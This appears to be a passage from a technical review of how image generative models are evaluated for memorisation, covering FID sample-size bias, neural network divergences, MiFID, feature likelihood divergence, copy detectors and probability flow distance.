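Sample size also affects Marion and Wu's comparison, because they matched the number of generated images to each reference set, which had 2,048 images for training and 5,120 for test. If the sampling bias is proportional to $1/M$, as it roughly is for larger samples, a set of 2,048 CIFAR-10 images adds about 20 points to FID and a set of 5,120 adds about 8. A model that only copies its training images would then score about 20 against those images and 36 against the test images. If the test comparison had also used 2,048 reference images and 2,048 generated ones, the second score would be about 60. The unequal sizes may therefore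 have made a real gap look smaller.

A fairer check would compare the same generated images with $R$ training images and with $R$ held-out images. For a model that only copies its $N$ training images, the FID against the training images contains a term proportional to $1/R - 1/N$, because those $R$ images are a subset of the ones it copies. Against held-out images, the term is proportional to $1/R + 1/N$. The difference is proportional to $2/N$, which is twice the population FID that copying $N$ images would give.

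This comes to about 1.6 points for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only about 0.05 for ImageNet's 1.28 million. The FID between ImageNet's training and validation photographs is 1.68, and ordinary differences between the two sets account for more than half of that, roughly twenty times the 0.05. Comparing the two FIDs works best for small training sets, where copying is usually easy to find by looking for each output's nearest training image.

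*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) reached a similar conclusion earlier with different models, called GLO models, which learn to reconstruct each training image from its own list of numbers. Comparing their FIDs on training and test images did not reveal memorisation. The paper detected it by searching for the input that makes the generator reproduce a given image as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining error. If the generator has memorised its training images, this error is lower for them than for held-out images.

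Held-out images are therefore still useful when a test examines images one at a time. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the test loss separated from the training loss around when the network began copying. This loss measures how well the network removes noise from particular photographs, so the network does better on photographs it was trained on.

Held-out images can also show whether a score designed to detect copying actually detects it. Stein and colleagues took two such scores, $C_T$ and AuthPct, and replaced the training images with test images, which the models could not have memorised. Both scores barely changed, so they must have been measuring something other than memorisation, possibly how realistic the generated images were or how much of the variety in real images they covered.

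## What a metric would need in order to measure generalisation

A metric can reward generalisation only if copying the training set clearly worsens the score. Gulrajani and colleagues showed that copying a large training set hardly affects a score that evaluators can estimate from a small batch of outputs. Metrics designed to avoid this limit use far more images, compare the outputs with the training set, or track which image a model generates from each noise input.

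### Why a score that needs few images can't detect copying

Recall that if $m$ generated images are always enough to estimate a score to within $\epsilon$, copying $m^2$ of a model's images gives a population score less than $2\epsilon$ from the model's own. To see why, compare model A, which makes endless new images, with model B, which only repeats a fixed stock of $m^2$ images from A:

1. Draw $m$ images from B, which means drawing from the stock with replacement.
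2. The probability that no image appears twice is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{m^2}\right) \approx e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$$

3. A batch without repeats could just as well have come from A, since A made every image in the stock.
4. The estimate from such a batch must be within $\epsilon$ of A's score and also within $\epsilon$ of B's, so the two scores are less than $2\epsilon$ apart.

The exponent in step 2 comes from adding up the fractions $i/m^2$, which gives $(m-1)/(2m)$, or nearly 1/2. The probability of no repeats would be below 1% with a stock of $m^2/10$ images, and 95% with a stock of $10m^2$.

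No real estimate is always within $\epsilon$ of the true score, and Gulrajani and colleagues concede that their condition is slightly too strict. The argument still works if the estimate is within $\epsilon$ 95% of the time. Suppose a stock's score differs from A's by $2\epsilon$ or more. An estimate can't be within $\epsilon$ of both scores, so at most 5% of batches from this stock give an estimate within $\epsilon$ of A's. Even if none of those batches had repeats, they would be only $0.05/0.61$, or 8%, of the batches without repeats. The other 92% would give a wrong estimate for A. But averaged over all possible stocks, batches without repeats are ordinary batches from A, and only 5% of those can be wrong. Therefore at most $0.05/0.92$, or about 5%, of stocks can have scores that differ from A's by $2\epsilon$ or more.

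A training set is a random sample from the true distribution. If a model outputs random copies from a training set of $N$ images, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ outputs will contain few repeats and look much like a sample of new images. That is about 224 outputs for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 1,131 for ImageNet's 1.28 million. If 1,131 outputs are enough to estimate a score accurately, a model that copies all of ImageNet will score almost as well as a perfect one. This is the drawback of scores such as CMMD, which gives consistent results with 1,000 images.

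A metric must need many images to detect copying, but needing many images is not enough. The plug-in FID is still biased at 50,000 images, yet its population value hardly penalises copying from a large stock of real photographs. No metric can check from a model's outputs whether it covers the whole true distribution if that distribution contains something like $10^{50}$ different images. Gulrajani and colleagues point out that no application that relies only on the model's outputs could depend on such coverage either.

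The limit applies to evaluators who don't know what is in the stock. If they have the training set, one exact copy is enough to show that a model copies.

### Beating the training set

Gulrajani and colleagues' criterion for a useful model is that its distribution $p_\theta$ should be closer to the true one than the training set is. With $D$ as the chosen distance, this means

$$D(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{data}}) < D(p_{\mathrm{emp}}, p_{\mathrm{data}})$$

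If estimating $D$ takes few images, the right-hand side is close to zero and hardly any model can pass. So the criterion is useful only with a distance that heavily penalises copying.

Passing shows that a model has learned something beyond its training images, but the model may still copy them most of the time. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are copies of random training images and 10% are perfect new images. KID is the squared distance between two averages, and the new images move the model's average a tenth of the way from the training set's average to the true average. The model's population KID is therefore $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times that of the training set, so it passes.

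### Training a network to separate real from generated images

Gulrajani and colleagues looked for a suitable distance among neural network divergences. To calculate one, an evaluator trains a new network, the critic, to give different outputs for real and generated images. The divergence is the largest separation that any critic $f$ of the chosen design can reach:

$$D_{\mathrm{NN}} = \sup_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\big(f(x), f(g)\big)\big]$$

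Here $x$ is a real image, $g$ is a generated one and $\Delta$ measures how well the critic separates them. If a generator repeats a small set of images, the critic can memorise the set and recognise every output. A larger critic can memorise more images, so its size determines how large a repeated set it can detect.

Their example, the CNN divergence, uses a critic with three convolutional layers. Training takes 100,000 steps with 256 images each, so the critic sees about 25 million generated images. On CIFAR-10, they compared several models with the test images, and lower values are better:

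| Model | CNN divergence |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, a GAN | 12.97 |
| Copied training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++, which generates pixels one at a time | 16.17 |
| Variational autoencoder | 18.11 |

In a separate comparison against held-out images, the divergence was 12.9 for the GAN and 14.7 for copying, although FID and the Inception Score both ranked copying far ahead. When the training images were the reference instead, the divergence for copying fell to 0.00017, while the GAN's barely changed, at 12.8. Using held-out images therefore reveals copying here, which it rarely does with FID.

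The CNN divergence is also much more sensitive to the number of photographs a model copies. To beat the GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures, a model had to copy more than a million photographs under the CNN divergence, compared with 1,024 under FID. When the critic had a quarter as many channels per layer, 32,768 were enough.

The GAN had an advantage in the CIFAR-10 comparison because it trained against a critic with the same objective as the one used to score it. The two other models scored worse than copying, which may reflect how they trained more than whether they generalise. The comparison was also uneven because the table gives the best result for each type of model, chosen from 64 GANs but only 10 models of each other type.

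A critic that can memorise generated images can also memorise the test set. To find out whether this changes rankings, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores correlated strongly. But all 64 models were GANs trained on the same photographs, so the result doesn't show that a small test set gives the right ranking when only one of the models being compared copies its training images.

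Zhang and colleagues tried a neural network divergence on diffusion models, but it was uninformative. It had the same value for models trained on 256 images and on 65,536, and it rose for training sets between those sizes, where image quality dropped. They used 50,000 outputs per model, while the CNN divergence uses 25 million. With so few, the critic may have memorised the whole batch every time, which would give all the models similar scores. Generating 25 million images is feasible with a GAN, but it takes much more compute with a diffusion model, which runs its network many times per image.

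### Penalising closeness to the training images

With the training set available, evaluators need far fewer outputs. *Memorization-informed FID* (MiFID) multiplies the FID by a penalty if the generated images are too close to the training images. It first calculates a memorisation distance

$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_j\left(1 - \frac{|g_i^\top y_j|}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}\right)$$

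where $g_i$ and $y_j$ are the feature vectors of the generated and training images. The fraction is 1 for an exact copy, so $s = 0$ if every output is a copy. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the FID is divided by $s$ plus a tiny constant. Otherwise it stays the same.

*On Training Sample Memorization* describes how this worked in a public competition to generate dog pictures. The organisers supplied 20,579 training photographs, and 924 teams submitted more than 11,000 models. Each model had to produce 10,000 images within nine hours on one GPU, without internet access. The organisers then read the code of the 1,000 highest-ranked entries.

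Almost all the entries they removed came from teams that had deliberately copied training images. Some teams submitted training photographs with cropping, blending or added noise. Others fed the photographs through a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The most elaborate entries looked like ordinary GANs, but their discriminators were trained only on real images in the first stage, so they learned to recognise members of the training set. In the second stage, the generator learned to map each input code to one of those images. These entries were among the best by FID.

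MiFID separated most of the copying entries from the legitimate ones and cut reviewing time to about a fifth. It still penalised some legitimate entries and missed some that copied, so participants could appeal and the organisers checked code for copying. The organisers set the final threshold after seeing the entries. They describe MiFID as a quick way to screen competition entries, not as a replacement for FID.

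One difficulty is that $s$ is an average. If $\tau = 0.2$ and a model's new images have an average distance of 0.3, up to a third of its outputs could be exact copies without any penalty. Just above that fraction, its score would suddenly become five times worse. *SolidMark* (2025) discusses a similar problem with percentiles of similarity scores, which can misrepresent how much a model copies if a few scores are extreme. Counting the outputs above a similarity threshold has worked better.

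MiFID also has no baseline for how close new images should be to the training set. Even legitimate entries tended to be closer to it when their FIDs were better, so a strict threshold could penalise a model for being realistic. Rankings also depend on the choice of network. The organisers used Inception for the public ranking and another image classifier, NASNet, for the final one. The top 500 legitimate entries moved by an average of 95 places between the two FID rankings.

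### Feature likelihood divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed feature likelihood divergence (FLD), which penalises copies without a threshold. It returns to the idea of scoring a model by the probability it gives to held-out images, but estimates that probability from the model's outputs:

1. Compute feature vectors for the generated, training and test images.
2. Place a Gaussian at each generated image, so that together they form a probability density.
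3. Choose a width for each Gaussian to make the training images as probable as possible.
4. Measure how probable the resulting density makes the test images.

If a generated image is a copy, step 3 shrinks its Gaussian almost to a point, because this makes the matching training image extremely probable. The narrow Gaussian then gives no probability to any test image. In symbols,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\, g_j,\, \sigma_j^2 I\right), \qquad \mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\overline{\log \hat p(x_{\mathrm{test}})} - C$$

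where $\sigma_j$ is the width of the Gaussian at $g_j$, the bar denotes an average over the test images, and $C$ is a constant that gives a perfect generator a score of 0. Lower is better. Unrealistic images and missing variety also raise FLD, because they leave test images far from any Gaussian.

FLD therefore responds to fidelity, diversity and novelty together, but Jiralerspong and colleagues found that fidelity had the largest effect and novelty the smallest, unless every image was a copy. The formula suggests why. If a share $c$ of the outputs are copies, their Gaussians stop contributing to the density, which falls at each test image to $1 - c$ times its former value. With feature vectors of length 1,024, as DINOv2 ViT-L/14 produces, this adds only 0.07 to FLD when half the outputs are copies, and 0.22 when 90% are. The increase is somewhat larger in practice, because fewer new images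 remain to cover the test set. Two of the best CIFAR-10 models in their results, StyleGAN-XL and PFGM++, had FLDs of 5.58 and 4.58, a gap of 1.00, so a model that copies often could easily get a better FLD than one that never does.

The generalisation gap, which is the FLD on training images minus the FLD on test images, is a more direct test for copying. A negative gap means that the outputs fit the training images better than the test images. One experiment gradually replaced a generator's images with training photographs, after altering both in the same way, for example by blurring them. The gap was the only measure that detected the copies under every alteration.

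But a gap may appear even without copying, because step 3 fits the widths to training images. FLD can also become slow on large, complex datasets because it needs many samples for a reliable estimate, according to *PALATE* (2025), which proposes a successor.

### What copy detectors respond to

Stein and colleagues tested three automated copy detectors on images from real generators:

- AuthPct is the percentage of generated images that count as authentic. An image fails if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other.
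- The $C_T$ score compares how far generated and held-out images are from their nearest training images. A negative score is supposed to indicate copying.
- The third detector, from an earlier version of FLD, is the percentage of Gaussians that overfit.

All three worked in a controlled test, where Stein and colleagues made every image in a set a closer and closer reconstruction of a training photograph. To test the three on actual generators, the researchers needed to know which models copied, so they searched 100,000 images from each of 41 models for near-exact copies of training photographs. Most CIFAR-10 models had produced some, but they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying in models trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms.

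None of the detectors reliably matched the amount of copying in the CIFAR-10 models. AuthPct and $C_T$ barely changed when test images replaced the training set. Stein and colleagues suggest this is because AuthPct mainly responds to image quality, while $C_T$ mainly responds to a loss of variety as a model avoids the rarer parts of the distribution. They recommend searching for copies directly, although this takes work and careful tuning.

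Jiralerspong and colleagues scored the same generated images, and their ImageNet results show how misleading the detectors can be:

| Model | FLD | Generalisation gap | AuthPct | $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 8.46 | −0.40 | 84.1 | 98.7 |
| MaskGIT | 6.74 | −0.63 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| LDM | 3.41 | −0.74 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| DiT-XL-2 | 1.98 | −0.99 | 65.8 | 22.6 |

DiT-XL-2 had the best FLD, but its generalisation gap suggested the most overfitting. About 34% of its images counted as inauthentic under AuthPct, but Stein and colleagues found close imitation of training photographs in fewer than 0.5%. $C_T$ was positive, indicating no copying, for every model in this comparison and for all eight CIFAR-10 models in the same results, although copying was common on CIFAR-10.

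*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) explains why $C_T$ can fail to distinguish copying from low variety. In its example, the data have ten Gaussian features with variance 1. The generator never sees the training set, but its outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.7. They stay near the centre, where training data are densest, so they lie closer to the training points than held-out data do. The statistic behind $C_T$, $Z_U$, was −9.8, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of copying.

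They correct this by using the held-out images as a baseline:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images, chosen by a random split.
2. Calculate how much closer the outputs are to the training images, by any chosen measure.
3. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" 199 times and repeat the calculation each time.
4. Report $p = (1 + b)/200$, where $b$ is the number of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the original.

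If a model doesn't depend on its particular training images, the "training" and "held-out" labels are interchangeable and a small $p$ is unlikely. For the narrow generator, $p$ was 0.91, because its outputs were as close to the held-out data as to the training data.

They then applied several measures to small CIFAR-10 generators. Four of the generators produced copies in at least a fifth of their outputs, and 24 produced at most six copies in 500 outputs.

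| Measure | Baseline | Copying models detected, of 4 | Other models flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | normal distribution | 4 | 10 |
| $Z_U$ | shuffled labels | 4 | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearest to a training image | shuffled labels | 4 | 7 |
| Number of near-duplicates | shuffled labels | 4 | 0 |

Some of the models flagged with shuffled labels had overfitted. An overfitted model's outputs can lean towards the training images without reproducing any of them. Counting only near-duplicates separates copying from this kind of overfitting. This count was also more sensitive, detecting ten copies among 500 outputs in every trial, while the share of nearest neighbours needed about fifty.

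The perfect result for near-duplicates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Majhi and Bagchi decided which models had copied using almost the same distance cutoff as the test itself. The test also needs held-out images from a random split, which nobody has for Stable Diffusion. It checks only for copying, so a generator of pure noise would pass.

### Separate scores or a single number

A copying test should be paired with a measure of fidelity. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) recommends this combination for generated MRI scans, after finding that FID improved as the share of duplicated training images rose. In an example with two-dimensional Gaussian data from *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), one set of generated points lay close to the training points, and the other followed the same distribution but lay farther from them.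 The two sets had almost the same Fréchet distance to the training data, but $Z_U$ distinguished them.

Separate fidelity and novelty scores can mislead if they come from different images. A model could get a good FID from copies of training images while its new images, which make up its novelty score, are poor. Evaluators can avoid this by removing the copies before measuring fidelity. The scores must still be reliable, and Räisä and colleagues found that every fidelity and diversity metric they tested failed many basic checks.

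Other researchers are still looking for a single number that measures both quality and novelty. *Transport Novelty Distance* (2025), designed for models that generate new materials, computes one by matching the features of generated materials with those of the training set.

### Comparing images made from the same noise

Zhang and colleagues use more information about the model than its outputs. A diffusion model can turn noise into an image without any further randomness, by following the probability flow equation

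$$dx_t = -t\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\,dt$$

from a high noise level $T$ down to zero. Here $p_t$ is the distribution of images after adding noise with standard deviation $t$, and the gradient points towards noisy images that are more probable. For each distribution $p$, the equation determines which image $\Phi_p(x_T)$ comes from noise $x_T$. Probability flow distance (PFD), the distance behind Zhang and colleagues' two errors, compares these images for two distributions:

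$$\mathrm{PFD}(p, q) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x_T}\,\big\lVert \Psi(\Phi_p(x_T)) - \Psi(\Phi_q(x_T)) \big\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

$\Psi$ is a network that supplies feature vectors, usually one built for copy detection.

If we leave out $\Psi$, a Gaussian with one feature gives $\Phi(x_T) = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is the noise scaled to have standard deviation 1. The squared PFD between two such Gaussians is $(\mu_g - \mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2$, which equals the one-feature FID.

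The two measures differ for other distributions. The earlier generator that produced only −2 and 2 had an FID and a KID of 0 against a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. Its flow maps noise $z$ to 2 when $z$ is positive and to −2 when $z$ is negative, while the Gaussian's flow maps $z$ to $2z$. The average squared difference is $4\,\mathbb{E}(|z| - 1)^2 \approx 1.62$, so the PFD is about 1.27. The guarantee that only identical distributions have a distance of zero can fail with $\Psi$, since different images may have the same feature vector.

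Pairing the images also removes most of the sample-size problem. If a model has exactly the right flow, both images in every pair are the same, so its measured PFD is 0 even with one pair, unlike a plug-in FID. For other models, the average squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the squared PFD. Zhang and colleagues measured PFD on five CIFAR-10 batches at each of several sizes, and the results hardly varied between batches of 10,000 images.

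The $m^2$ limit doesn't apply either, because the evaluator knows which noise produced each image. Given the same noise, a model that only reproduces images from a large fixed stock would usually give a different image from the true flow, even if its batch contained no repeats.

This is also why PFD doesn't work for GANs, which have no fixed rule for matching noise to images. One GAN could turn noise $z$ into the image that another makes from $-z$, so their paired images would differ even though their distributions were identical. A diffusion model could have a milder form of this problem if it reached the right distribution by a slightly different flow.

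To measure generalisation, an evaluator also needs the flow of the true distribution. Nobody knows it for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues use the teacher's flow instead. The flow of the training set needs no such substitute. Its gradient has an exact formula:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\sum_i w_i\, y^{(i)} - x\right), \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

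The sum is a weighted average of the training images, and nearly all the weight goes to the closest one as the noise disappears. An evaluator could use this flow to calculate the training set's PFD from the teacher and check whether a student is closer to the teacher than the training set is, as Gulrajani and colleagues' criterion requires.

PFD can also show how much a student depends on its particular training images. Zhang and colleagues split the average squared error into a bias, which students trained on different samples share, and a variance, which differs between them. When students trained on 65,536 images, larger networks had less bias but more variance. They estimated both parts from only two students per setting, using the average of the two in place of the average over all possible training sets. This halves the estimated variance and adds the missing half to the squared bias.

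Some findings depend on which network supplies the features. With copy-detection features and 65,536 training images, student networks of intermediate size had the lowest error, but this pattern disappeared with DINOv2 features. When error was measured in raw pixels, students of all sizes performed almost equally once they were trained on at least 32,768 images, although the larger ones reproduced fine detail better.

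A low error also doesn't rule out copying. The teacher was trained on CIFAR-10, and Stein and colleagues found that most generators trained on that dataset copy some of its photographs. If the teacher does too, a student that matches it perfectly will produce the same copies and still have a generalisation error of zero.
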